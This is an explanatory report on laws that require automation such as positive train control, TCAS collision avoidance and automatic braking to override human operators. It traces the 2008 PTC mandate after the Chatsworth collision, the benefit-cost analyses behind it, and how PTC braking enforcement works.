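# Laws That Require Automation to Override Human Operators, from Positive Train Control to Automatic Emergency Braking

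## What it means for a law to put automation above a human operator

An automation mandate is a law or rule that requires a machine to act in place of the person at the controls, or that ranks the machine's instruction above a human's. Most safety equipment has no such authority. If a driver ignores a low-tire-pressure light for a week, the car does not intervene. Positive train control (PTC), by contrast, can control a train's speed and movement when the engineer fails to take appropriate action, and can stop the train before it passes a red signal, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *PTC System Information*.

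Laws of this kind cover railroads, airliners and road vehicles. Besides PTC, the main systems covered are the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which gives airline pilots instructions to climb or descend; electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a car's skid; and automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when a crash is imminent. More recent legislation covers speed limiters and systems that detect impaired drivers. Here, "operator" means any train engineer, pilot, air traffic controller or driver whose control these laws limit.

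### Degrees of automated authority

The mildest arrangement is a warning system, such as a seat-belt chime, which alerts the operator and leaves the action to them. Railroads have a stricter version. The federal train-control rules in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations require an alarm to sound when a cab signal changes to a more restrictive display, and to continue until someone in the cab works an acknowledging device. The system can force that acknowledgment, but it cannot force the engineer to slow down.

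A machine may instead add to what the operator is already doing. In an emergency, drivers often hit the brake pedal quickly but too lightly, and brake assist then adds force. The driver has chosen to brake, and the machine changes only how hard the car brakes.

Some machines go further and act when the operator does not, as a clothes iron does when it switches itself off after someone leaves it standing. An action the machine takes itself is called an intervention. Automatic train stop, an older railroad technology, works this way, and the eCFR rules allow railroads to add a device that lets the engineer "forestall" the braking. On one common type, the train brakes unless the engineer acknowledges a restrictive signal within a set time of at most 30 seconds. Forestalling is a form of operator override, which is the operator's ability to cancel, overpower or switch off an intervention. Its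 weakness is that an engineer can acknowledge the signal out of habit, which prevents the automatic braking, and then forget to slow down.

Some interventions give the operator no way to override them. A rental scooter with a built-in speed cap will not exceed it however hard the rider twists the throttle. Once an automatic train stop begins to brake, it keeps the brakes on until the train has stopped. If the equipment has a reset device, the rules require either that it cannot release the brakes before then or that the engineer must leave the normal seat to reach it. But the same rules forbid the equipment to interfere with the engineer's own use of the brake valve, so the engineer can still stop the train at any time and loses only the ability to keep it moving.

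Finally, a machine's instruction to an operator may outrank another person's. Procedures drafted at the ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, direct pilots to follow a collision-avoidance instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's, unless following it would endanger the airplane. The procedures also give stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over the collision-avoidance system.

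These degrees cannot be ranked simply from less automation to more, because a system may automate some parts of a task and not others. Engineers commonly divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. TCAS does the first three and leaves the flying to the pilot, yet its instructions take precedence over a controller's. PTC can do all four, but most of the time it runs in the background while the engineer drives. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that the choice of what to automate matters because automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. Operators may over-rely on the machine, leaving it tasks it does not perform, and may lose skills. Where a railroad uses one of the newer computer-based systems to run a train fully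 automatically, the eCFR rules require engineers to keep starting and stopping trains by hand on some trips, and to stay in practice by means such as four hours of manual driving or four hours in a simulator.

### Requiring equipment, performance or obedience

A legislature that wants automation to override a human operator can write the requirement in several ways, one of which is to require equipment. For example, on track fitted with train-stop or train-control systems, the locomotive that controls a train's brakes must carry working apparatus that responds to the trackside equipment. An inspector can easily check that the apparatus is present and working, but this does not show how well it protects people.

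A performance requirement sets a measurable result. For example, a train-stop system must begin to apply the brakes within eight seconds of detecting a more restrictive signal. The PTC rules are broader. They set what the eCFR calls "performance-based safety standards", which require a system to reliably prevent certain kinds of accident, including collisions between trains, but leave much of the technology to the railroads. Designs therefore vary. The Federal Railroad Administration describes a system on Amtrak's Northeast Corridor that uses trackside transponders, and another, chosen by CSX, Norfolk Southern, Union Pacific and BNSF, that uses satellite positioning and data communications. Federal policy generally favors this approach. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) instructs agencies to write technologically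 neutral rules and, where feasible, to specify objectives instead of conduct.

A law can require the operator to obey the automation. The European air rule, in the British version reproduced in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, provides that pilots "shall" follow the system's instruction at once, even if it conflicts with one from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ("ACAS" is the international name for collision-avoidance systems such as TCAS.) The American rule on controllers' clearances is softer. The eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* forbids a pilot to deviate from a clearance, but lists a response to a TCAS instruction among the exceptions. Read alone, that sentence permits the pilot to leave the clearance but doesn't require it.

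How a mandate can fail depends on whether it requires obedience or equipment. An obedience rule works only if the human complies, so the human error that the machine is meant to correct can recur as a refusal or a misunderstanding. An equipment rule can fail when the equipment does, and the law then has to settle who is in charge. Under the eCFR rules for older train-control systems, the crew takes over at reduced speed if the device fails on the way. The train may go on to the next point where the crew can report the fault, at no more than 40 miles per hour where block signals protect the line and 20 where they do not.

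### Who makes the rules

In the United States the process often begins with an accident. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and recommends measures to the federal and state agencies, manufacturers, transport companies and unions that can carry them out, but it cannot impose them. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. In 2025 it issued 131, and closed 67 as acceptably answered and 9 as unacceptably answered. These figures cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the board counts closures once for each recipient and usually follows a recommendation for several years before closing it.

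The board's tools are publicity and persistence. From 1990 to 2023 it kept a "Most Wanted" list of safety improvements, and the NTSB's *Advocacy* names the PTC regulations among the changes it helped bring about. The list did not always persuade regulators. In one update, the NTSB announced that it was removing an item because the Federal Railroad Administration had refused to adopt it.

Agencies inside the Department of Transportation write the binding rules. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) writes and enforces railroad safety rules, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying. The department's current rulemaking procedures took effect in May 2026 and largely restore ones it repealed in 2021, so most existing mandates went through an earlier version. An agency that wants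 a rule must now first file a request naming the market failure or statute that makes the rule necessary, and senior department officials must approve the request. The agency then publishes a proposal with its supporting evidence and takes public comments, typically for 60 days if the rule is significant. Significant rules include those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The White House budget office reviews significant rules before they are published. Rules with annual costs of $100 million or more need a further round of public notice. Agencies must also identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each new significant rule.

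Congress can interrupt this sequence by ordering an agency to issue a rule. It did so for PTC in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008, and the Federal Railroad Administration carried out that requirement in *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010). The U.S. Department of Transportation tells its agencies not to issue a rule unless they expect its benefits to exceed its costs, but it makes exceptions for rules that the law requires and for compelling safety needs. Under an exception, an agency may issue a rule whose expected costs exceed its expected benefits if it explains its reasons and why a cheaper alternative would be inadequate.

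### Putting a price on prevented deaths

The test is benefit-cost analysis, in which an agency estimates a rule's benefits and costs in dollars. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, every proposed and final rule needs an economic analysis, however small. The largest benefit of a safety rule is usually the deaths and injuries it prevents, so the analyst needs a dollar value for preventing them.

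That price is the value of a statistical life. The FAA stresses in its handbook of economic values that the figure values reductions in risk, not life as such. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one life would be saved. The U.S. Department of Transportation currently uses that figure for analyses in 2025 dollars, according to a March 2026 update to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure rises with prices and real incomes, and sometimes with new research. In February of 2008, the year Congress ordered PTC, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2008) set it at $5.8 million after concluding that its previous figure was seriously out of date.

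A rule's costs tend to come early, while its benefits arrive over many years. Economists value a future dollar less than a dollar today, partly because today's dollar can earn a return in the meantime, so they convert every future sum to its present value. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate.

Here is an invented example. A rule requires a $210 device on each of one million new trucks, so it costs $210 million at the start. The devices prevent two deaths a year for ten years and have no other effect. At $14.2 million each, the prevented deaths are worth $28.4 million a year, or $284 million over the decade, and the rule seems to pay for itself comfortably. Discounting can reverse that result:

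| Discount rate | Present value of benefits | Benefits minus costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $255 million | +$45 million |
| 3 percent | $242 million | +$32 million |
| 7 percent | $199 million | −$11 million |

All three rates have appeared in official guidance. The White House budget office's 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, told agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent. The 2023 revision dropped the 7 percent rate and made 2 percent the default, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that the budget office withdrew that revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit Cost Analysis* (2026) prescribes 7 percent throughout for transport grant applicants. The value of a statistical life is also unsettled. For 2024 the FAA used $13.2 million but relayed the department's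 advice to test results with values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million. A proportional range would be wide enough to turn the invented rule from success to failure at 3 percent and from failure to success at 7 percent.

One commenter on the 2026 procedures objected that benefit-cost analysis should not be used to justify safety rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation kept the requirement but agreed that the analysis should not decide such questions alone. Automation mandates add a particular reason for caution, because the two deaths a year in the example depend on an earlier judgment about how often the machine will act correctly when the operator would not, and how often it will intervene when there is no hazard (a false activation). Someone has to make that judgment before there is anything to discount, and when Congress orders a rule by statute, it can make the judgment itself, whatever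 the benefit-cost analysis shows. The question for each mandate is therefore what persuaded lawmakers that human control was the hazard.

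## How Congress came to require positive train control

Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control in October 2008, about five weeks after a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The NTSB had been recommending some form of automatic train control since 1970, but three official reports had found that such a system would cost far more than the accidents it would prevent.

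### The train-stop orders of the 1920s

In 1906, before the NTSB or the FRA existed, Congress asked the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which then regulated railroads, to study devices that could control trains automatically. The Transportation Act of 1920 allowed the ICC to require them. In 1922 the ICC imposed the first US requirement for machines to override inattentive engineers. It ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train stop or automatic train control on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

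In 1947 the ICC ordered any railroad that ran trains at 80 miles per hour or more to install automatic train stop, automatic train control or cab signals, which repeat the trackside signals on a display in front of the engineer. At the time, train stop or train control covered about 14,100 miles of track and cab signals about 8,100. The commission expected its order to add another 27,156 miles. But a railroad could avoid the expense by limiting its trains to 79 miles per hour, and one that ran them faster could comply by installing only cab signals, which did not have to slow or stop the train.

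Railroads later removed much of the older equipment. From 1937 railroads needed the ICC's permission to change their signal systems, and after the Second World War the commission often let them remove train control. In its 2009 analysis of the PTC rule, the Federal Railroad Administration explained that the equipment was expensive to install and maintain, and that intercity passenger service was declining. Railroads were also losing revenue to the new interstate highways while the government still regulated their rates, and many went bankrupt. The FRA concluded that the removals allowed collisions to continue, since only operating rules were left to prevent them. Even so, when the agency reviewed the 80-mile-per-hour threshold in 1983, it found no compelling reason to change it.

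### The NTSB's count of preventable accidents

On August 20, 1969, two Penn Central trains collided head-on near Darien, Connecticut, killing 4 people and injuring 45. In response, the NTSB asked the FRA in 1970 only to study whether to require automatic train control at places where passenger trains have to meet other trains.

The National Transportation Safety Board broadened its requests as the accidents continued. After a commuter train and a freight train collided in Massachusetts in 1986, injuring 153 people, the board asked the Federal Railroad Administration to require systems that would keep trains apart. It put these systems on its first Most Wanted List in 1990 and kept them there until Congress required them in 2008. In 1996, an Amtrak train hit a commuter train at Silver Spring, Maryland, killing 11 people. The board then asked for train control on all track used by commuter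 and intercity passenger trains.

The FRA replied in 1998 that the technology was too expensive. Passenger railroads often run on track that freight railroads own, so they could gain little unless the freight companies invested too. The agency also warned that the cost might force passenger railroads to cut service and push travelers into less safe forms of transport.

The board's evidence came from its own investigations, in which it judged whether a working train control system would have prevented each accident. Ellig and Horney (2016), in *Preventing a Regulatory Train Wreck*, a paper for the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University, collected the board's published totals. In 1987 the board told the FRA that train control could have prevented most of the 50 major collisions it had investigated since 1967. In 1998 it put the number of preventable accidents at more than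 1,000. In 2005 one of its directors counted 38 preventable accidents among those investigated in the previous six years. These figures cover different periods and apparently different kinds of accident, so they cannot be compared. Ellig and Horney correctly object that the board never estimated the total deaths, injuries or damage that PTC would prevent, although comparing costs with benefits was never the board's job.

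A working group of FRA and industry experts made a more systematic count. They went through accident records for 1988 to 2001 and identified 728 accidents that PTC could have prevented, or 52 a year. A 2008 Senate committee report attributed an estimate of 40 to 60 a year, causing 7 deaths and 55 injuries, to the NTSB. Ellig and Horney could not find where the board had published that estimate, but it is consistent with the working group's count. So the FRA could roughly agree with the NTSB on how many accidents PTC could prevent and still oppose a mandate. The FRA later calculated that the average accident in the group's database cost about $1.2 million, including deaths and injuries.

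### Three reports against a mandate

In the first of the three reports, in 1994, the FRA told Congress that safety benefits alone could not justify a mandate. The agency instead proposed to develop the technology with the industry and committed about $40 million to prototypes.

An advisory group of railroads, unions, suppliers and government officials produced the second report in 1999. It defined the core functions of PTC as preventing collisions between trains, enforcing speed limits and protecting track workers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs*, the group estimated that PTC would cost the largest freight railroads $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years. It valued the avoided accidents at about $500 million to $850 million.

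Congress asked for an update in 2003, partly because the technology had changed. The FRA's 2004 report compared two hypothetical systems, one 85 percent effective at preventing the relevant accidents and the other 98 percent. These percentages were assumptions given to a contractor, since no one had yet run PTC on a large scale across several freight railroads. Ellig and Horney report the resulting estimates for 2010:

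| Type of benefit | Annual value |
|---|---|
| Fewer railroad accidents | $35 million to $96 million |
| Savings for railroads | $299 million to $1.3 billion |
| Better service for shippers | $371 million to $2.5 billion |
| Public benefits from moving freight off the roads | $363 million to $699 million |

Maintenance alone would cost $182 million to $551 million a year, more than PTC's safety benefits were worth. With the other benefits included, PTC looked like an excellent investment. But the railroads, which stood to receive some of those benefits, denied that most of them existed, and the FRA declined to endorse its consultant's figures. The agency again decided against a mandate. In 2005 it issued performance standards for railroads that chose to install PTC.

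### Graniteville and the first bills

At 2:39 a.m. on January 6, 2005, a hand-operated switch in the wrong position sent a Norfolk Southern freight train onto a siding at Graniteville, South Carolina. The train hit a parked train, and the collision punctured a tank car of chlorine. Nine people died from the gas, 554 went to hospitals with breathing difficulties, and about 5,400 had to leave their homes, some for nearly two weeks.

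The line had no signals, so the engineer had not ignored one. About 40 percent of the North American network was similar "dark territory," where crews rely on instructions from dispatchers. The accident also showed that a freight train could endanger people who were not on board. Lawmakers later made toxic cargo one of the criteria for deciding which freight lines needed PTC.

Six congressional hearings between 2005 and 2007 touched on the costs or benefits of PTC. The railroads accepted the technology but wanted control over how fast they had to install it. Edward Hamberger, president of the Association of American Railroads, asked Congress to limit any requirement to busy main lines and to keep the timetable flexible. Matthew Rose, chief executive of the freight railroad BNSF, said that equipping all the largest freight railroads could cost $5 billion to $8 billion. David Solow ran the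 agency that operates Metrolink trains in Southern California. In July 2007, 14 months before a Metrolink train passed the red signal at Chatsworth, he also warned of the cost and said that railroads sharing track might need federal help to make their systems compatible.

Two unions supported the requirement. The Brotherhood of Railroad Signalmen endorsed the House version, and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen endorsed the Senate version, while describing PTC as a supplement to existing methods of train control. Earlier technology had helped railroads cut the average crew from four or five people to two or three, and labor feared that PTC would make one-person crews possible.

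The Bush administration opposed the mandate, arguing that the deadline was arbitrary, the technology was unproven, and nobody had shown that the safety benefits were worth the cost.

The House passed its bill by 377 votes to 38 on October 17, 2007. In the debate, a speaker supported the PTC requirement by noting that PTC had been on the NTSB's list since 1990 (Congressional Record, 2007). The Senate passed a different version by unanimous consent on August 1, 2008. Both chambers had voted for PTC before the Chatsworth collision, but they had not agreed on a text. According to a speech in the Congressional Record, some senators had blocked a conference with the House to try to kill the bill.

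### The Chatsworth collision

On the afternoon of September 12, 2008, Metrolink train 111 stopped at Chatsworth station in Los Angeles with its engineer, Robert Sanchez, alone in the locomotive. A Union Pacific freight train was approaching on the same track from the other direction. The dispatcher had set a switch about a mile beyond the station to send the freight train into a siding, so the signal facing the commuter train could show only red.

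The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 With Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* (2010) reconstructed what followed from the locomotive's recorder, the signal logs and the engineer's phone records:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:20:07 | Sanchez begins to release the brakes and leave the station |
| 4:21:03 | He receives a text message |
| 4:21:41 | The train's speed has reached 54 mph |
| 4:21:56 | The train passes the red signal at 44 mph |
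| 4:22:01 | The phone network logs a text message from Sanchez |
| 4:22:02 | The train runs through the switch |
| 4:22:23 | The trains collide, each moving at more than 40 mph |

Sanchez did not touch the throttle or brakes in the last 21 seconds before the collision. The freight crew came out of a tunnel into a curve, saw the other train and applied the emergency brakes a few seconds before impact. The collision drove the Metrolink locomotive 52 feet into the first passenger car. Twenty-five people died, including Sanchez, and emergency services took 102 injured passengers to hospitals.

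Several rules should have stopped the train, but all depended on the crew. Engineers had to call out every signal by radio, and conductors had to repeat any that was not green. Sanchez called a flashing yellow signal before the station, but the recordings contain no reply from the conductor. Neither man called the next signal, a solid yellow, which meant that Sanchez should be ready to stop at the signal after it. Because the train had stopped at the station, Sanchez should also have kept it below 40 miles per hour until he could see a signal to proceed.

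The conductor survived, and at a hearing in 2009 he maintained that the signal had been green when the train left the station, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Several people on the platform told investigators the same. If they were right, the railroad's equipment was at fault, and the accident was a poor argument for giving equipment more authority. But the NTSB (2010) concluded from signal records and tests that the signal was red and the signal system had worked as designed. Witnesses more than a mile away could not reliably have seen the signal's color in those lighting conditions.

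The board attributed the collision to Sanchez's texting, which the railroad's rules prohibited, and listed the lack of PTC as a contributing factor. It found that a PTC system would have stopped the train before the signal. It also recommended cameras in locomotive cabs and regular review of the recordings, because supervisors could not otherwise tell what an engineer was doing when alone. The cameras were meant to make engineers more careful but would have left them in control of the train.

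Older technology might also have helped at Chatsworth. The Congressional Research Service notes that the line there had no cab signals and no automatic train stop or train control, the technology that the ICC had ordered for other lines in 1922. One reported reason was the cost of equipping freight locomotives as well. Metrolink had been in a similar accident in 2002, when a freight train passed a stop signal at Placentia, California, and hit a Metrolink train, killing two people. The NTSB repeated its request for PTC after that accident.

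### What the crash changed in the law

Congress acted before the full investigation ended in January 2010. Within days of the crash, NTSB member Kitty Higgins said she believed PTC could have prevented it (Claims Journal, 2008). California's senators, Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer, introduced a separate bill to require PTC on all major railroads (Progressive Railroading, *Senate bill would require freight, commuter railroads to implement PTC*, 2008). On September 24, twelve days after the crash, the House approved a combined text that settled its differences with the Senate.

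The FRA's administrator, Joseph Boardman, was still cautious the day before that vote. In *Statement of Joseph H. Boardman* (2008), he told Boxer that the agency strongly supported PTC and listed 13 projects covering 2,559 miles of route. As obstacles, he cited a lack of radio spectrum, systems that did not work on other railroads' lines, and braking calculations that needed refinement. He urged Congress to adopt the administration's own safety bill, which did not address PTC.

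The bill's changes can be traced through the Congressional Research Service's account and a Senate notice, *House Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 2095* (2008):

| | House bill, October 2007 | Senate bill, August 2008 | Final act, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | End of 2014, with extensions of up to two years | End of 2018, or earlier if the transportation secretary chose | End of 2015 |
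| Railroads covered | Class I (the largest freight railroads) | Railroads that had to file risk-reduction plans | Class I, intercity passenger and commuter railroads |
| Penalty for missing the PTC deadline | None | None | Civil penalties |
| Vote | 377–38 | Unanimous consent | House by voice vote, Senate 74–24 |

The House requirement applied to Class I railroads and did not name commuter railroads such as Metrolink, but the final act did. The act covered main lines with regular passenger service, as well as Class I freight lines that carried at least 5 million gross tons a year and any cargo that is toxic to inhale. These lines totaled about 70,000 miles of track.

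It is harder to establish how much of this was due to the Chatsworth crash. The Los Angeles Times' *President signs rail safety act* reported that lawmakers had toughened the bill because of the crash, and the timing supports that. But negotiators already had to choose a date between 2014 and 2018, and they might have settled on 2015 anyway. The crash's clearest effect was to speed up the bill's passage, since the bill had no agreed text in early September but became law on October 16.

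The Senate had passed its version in August without a recorded objection, but 24 senators, all Republicans, voted against the final package on October 1, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 210*. Another 25 Republicans voted for it. Opposition probably grew because the package now included $13.1 billion for Amtrak and other passenger rail. An earlier Amtrak bill had drawn 22 Senate votes against it in 2007, before Congress attached it to rail safety legislation.

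Five senators cited Chatsworth during the final debate, and Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey also cited Graniteville. The same day, the NTSB released Sanchez's phone records. The Los Angeles Times' *Train engineer sent text message just before crash* reported that he had sent or received 57 text messages while on duty on the day of the crash. NTSB chairman Debbie Hersman later said that it had taken 25 more deaths and an act of Congress to move the technology forward.

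### Twenty dollars of cost for each dollar of safety

The FRA then had to write the rule and estimate its effects. The Federal Railroad Administration's analysis, completed in December 2009, covered 20 years:

| | 3 percent discount rate | 7 percent discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Development and equipment | $4.8 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Maintenance | $8.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Total cost | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
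| Safety benefits | $674 million | $440 million |
| Cost per dollar of safety benefit | about $20 | about $22 |

Neither the choice of discount rate nor uncertainty about the price of the equipment made much difference. Even with the FRA's lowest cost assumptions and a 3 percent discount rate, the rule cost about 14 times its safety benefits.

To estimate the benefits, the FRA started with the 728 accidents in the working group's database, which had cost about $63.9 million a year. The database generally left out major disasters because their official cause often remained "under investigation," so the agency added five "headline" accidents from the previous 40 years, including Graniteville and Chatsworth. The five had killed 106 people. The agency put the cost of Chatsworth at $383 million and Graniteville at $189 million, an average of $16.8 million per death, including injuries and damage.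 Applying that average to all 106 deaths and spreading the total over 40 years added $44.6 million a year.

The two amounts come to $108.5 million a year. The FRA assumed that other safety measures had already dealt with a quarter of this cost and that PTC would prevent 80 percent of the rest:

$108.5 million × 0.75 × 0.80 = $65.1 million a year

About $26 million of that came from preventing deaths. The department then valued a prevented death at $6 million, which means the FRA expected PTC to save about four lives a year. Maintaining the system would cost $816 million a year. The agency wrote that such an investment "does not make a lot of sense financially" if accident prevention were the only return.

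Costs would still exceed benefits with a higher value of life. At today's figure of $14.2 million, with injury values raised in proportion and costs left at their 2009 level, the annual benefit would be about $128 million, less than a sixth of the annual maintenance cost.

The FRA acknowledged that the rule's costs far exceeded its benefits but issued it anyway. It said the 2008 act required it to issue either the rule or a substitute that achieved the same ends. In its view, Congress had decided that public and employee safety warranted PTC despite the cost.

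### The case against Congress, and the replies

Ellig and Horney criticize how Congress reached that decision. Unlike an agency, Congress does not have to analyze a rule before requiring it. Ellig and Horney found that only one FRA witness in the six hearings mentioned the 2004 study, and that the committee reports ignored its conclusions. BNSF's figure was the only cost estimate witnesses gave. Nobody at the hearings discussed another way to reduce human error, and the closest thing to an alternative was the railroads' request for a flexible timetable.

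They also argue that Congress never asked why railroads would fail to prevent accidents whose costs they bear, and they cite a 91 percent fall in accidents caused by human error between 1978 and 2005. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the paper credits the improvement to mandatory training in one passage and to the railroads acting on their own in another.

The point about alternatives is stronger. Trespassing and collisions at road crossings accounted for 95 percent of rail-related deaths in the ten years to February 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the mandate addressed neither. Later events also suggest that Congress could have covered less track with little loss of safety. After the railroads sued, the FRA relaxed the rule in 2012 for about 10,000 miles of track that would no longer carry passengers or toxic cargo. At a 3 percent discount rate, it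 expected the change to save railroads $818 million and reduce safety benefits by at most $39 million.

Averages can understate rare disasters. The FRA's estimate rests on five accidents that happened to occur, and a chlorine release in a crowded city could kill far more people than Graniteville did. But spread over 20 years at a 3 percent rate, the rule cost about $838 million a year more than its safety benefits. To make up the difference, PTC would have to prevent more than two additional accidents on the scale of Chatsworth every year, or one disaster every 40 years costing about $33.5 billion, which at the FRA's average means roughly 2,000 deaths. Someone who thinks such a disaster likely could still defend the mandate on safety grounds, but nobody made that calculation for Congress.

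The estimates also left out some effects. The FRA could not put a value on new passenger services that might become cheaper to start once freight locomotives carried PTC. It expected passenger and freight traffic to grow, which would raise the number of accidents PTC could prevent. But it also warned that cautious automatic braking might reduce the number of trains a line could carry in the early years.

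The most important item the FRA left out of its main estimate was PTC's business benefits. It calculated that adding them could close the gap between costs and benefits within about 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate, or 25 years at 7 percent. Fuel savings of 5 percent would be worth $437.5 million a year. More reliable deliveries would let customers hold less stock and would move freight from trucks to trains, preventing road deaths. Railroads still disputed such claims, but the FRA pointed out that several were already developing PTC voluntarily, which suggested they expected some return.

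Ellig and Horney use this argument against a mandate, reasoning that railroads will buy PTC voluntarily if it pays for itself. That follows only if the railroads keep enough of the gains. The 2004 study had assumed that competition would force them to pass about 80 percent of productivity improvements on to their customers, and the benefits of safer roads would go to the public. A railroad could therefore sensibly refuse an investment that was good for the country as a whole. By 2009 the FRA believed that railroads were keeping a larger share, which weakens this case for a mandate.

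PTC alone would not produce most of these gains. Railroads would also need dispatching systems that did not yet exist, and at least two of the largest railroads had tried and failed to build one. The FRA thought that the mandate would divert money from this work and that the dispatching benefits were unlikely in the first ten years. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service reported that no US railroad was installing the more ambitious form of train control expected to increase capacity and reduce fuel use. It attributed this to the extra cost and the difficulty of meeting Congress's deadlines.

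## How positive train control works and what it has achieved

US railroads installed positive train control (PTC) as an overlay on their existing signals and dispatching, and the engineer still drives the train. They finished in December 2020, five years after the original deadline. Since then, the Federal Railroad Administration has had to deal with trains whose PTC equipment fails to start and crews who expect the system to do more than it does.

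### From movement authority to penalty brake

When a freight train approaches a red signal on a line with the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS), the satellite-based design that the largest US freight railroads chose, the onboard computer first has to know where the train is. It combines satellite positioning with a stored database of the track, according to the manufacturer's description, Wabtec's *I-ETMS*. Errors in the stored data can defeat the system. After a commuter train derailed in Japan in 2005, an audit found that the speeds that triggered automatic control on many curves were too high to prevent a derailment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

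The computer also needs the train's movement authority, which is permission to occupy the track up to a certain point. The railroad's control center sends authorities and speed restrictions to the locomotive by radio, and trackside units transmit the state of signals and switches. If the next signal is red, the computer treats it as the place where the train must stop.

The computer then predicts how much distance the train needs to stop, based on its speed and weight, how the weight is spread along the train, the slope, the wear on the brakes, and the grip between wheel and rail. A large freight train can need several miles. The computer constantly repeats the calculation to produce a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at which the train can still stop in time from each point on the track.

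As the train nears the curve, a display in the cab warns the engineer. If the engineer brakes in time, they keep control of the train. If not, the computer stops it with a "penalty" brake application.

### A worked stopping distance

The figures in this example are invented, but the method is the standard one. A train moving at speed v that slows at a constant rate a travels a distance of v² ÷ 2a before it stops. Suppose a freight train is moving at 50 miles per hour, or 73.3 feet per second, and its brakes slow it by 0.5 feet per second every second:

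73.3² ÷ (2 × 0.5) ≈ 5,380 feet

Air brakes on a long train take time to engage fully. If the delay is equivalent to 15 seconds at full speed, the train travels another 1,100 feet. With a 500-foot safety margin, the computer has to start braking 6,980 feet, or about 1.3 miles, before the signal. If the warning comes 30 seconds before braking starts, the train is then about 1.7 miles from the signal.

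The same formula gives the braking curve. Ignoring the delay and the margin, these are the highest speeds from which the train could stop:

| Distance to the stopping point | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 5,380 feet | 50 mph |
| 2,000 feet | 30 mph |
| 1,000 feet | 22 mph |
| 500 feet | 15 mph |
| 250 feet | 11 mph |

The accuracy of the computer's prediction depends on its estimate of how quickly the brakes will slow the train. If the train slows by 0.4 feet per second every second, it needs 1,340 feet more than predicted and passes the signal by about 840 feet. If it slows by 0.6, it stops about 1,400 feet too early. Designers traditionally guarded against overruns by adding a safety margin, called a target offset. But the Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm* (2009) explains that prediction errors can also cause unnecessary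 braking, which disrupts railroad operations.

The Federal Railroad Administration (2013) reported that the braking algorithms in early freight software were overly conservative and could interfere with normal driving. The computer could stop a train before an engineer who planned to brake later, but still safely, had the chance. Better predictions of stopping distance reduce this conflict but don't eliminate it. The agency's *Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement* gives a design goal that 99.5 percent of passenger trains should stop before the target, and notes that meeting this goal can make some trains less efficient.

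### Four kinds of accident

The law requires PTC to prevent four kinds of accident:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering established work zones
- trains running through a switch left in the wrong position

Many other accidents are not on this list, including those caused by a broken rail or a failed wheel bearing. PTC also does not have to detect a car stuck on a grade crossing or a person on the track, and such accidents cause most rail-related deaths. The Congressional Research Service notes that railroads could add crossing sensors that trigger a train's brakes, which might save more lives than preventing collisions between trains. Congress asked the FRA to study PTC's effectiveness at crossings but did not require the sensors.

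Another gap in PTC coverage is at passenger terminals. In September 2016 a New Jersey Transit engineer apparently fell asleep for a moment as his train reached the end of the platform at Hoboken. The train went through the bumper at the end of the track, killing one person and injuring more than 100. The FRA lets railroads omit PTC from some terminals where trains go no faster than 20 miles per hour. The NTSB accepted that PTC is poorly suited to terminals, since stopping distances there are very short and trains in tunnels cannot receive satellite signals. It recommended that the FRA consider other technologies.

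### Twelve years of installation

Congress gave the railroads seven years to install the system, but they took twelve. *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, shows that they were far behind less than three years before the deadline. By the end of 2012, railroads had spent $2.8 billion and installed about a third of the trackside communication units, but they had fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives that needed upgrades. Only one of the four largest freight railroads expected to finish on time.

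Part of the problem was that railroads had to develop more than 20 major components, test each one and make them work together. Officials told the GAO that rushing the tests could make the finished system less reliable. The FRA also had too few staff to observe field tests and certify systems, and it feared a backlog if most railroads submitted their safety plans at once.

PTC needs radio frequencies, which commuter railroads had particular trouble obtaining. It must also be interoperable, meaning that one railroad's locomotive must respond to another's equipment. US railroads routinely run trains over each other's track, so a company could equip its entire network and still have to wait for the other railroads that used it. Commuter railroads generally had to wait for the freight companies or Amtrak to equip the lines they shared.

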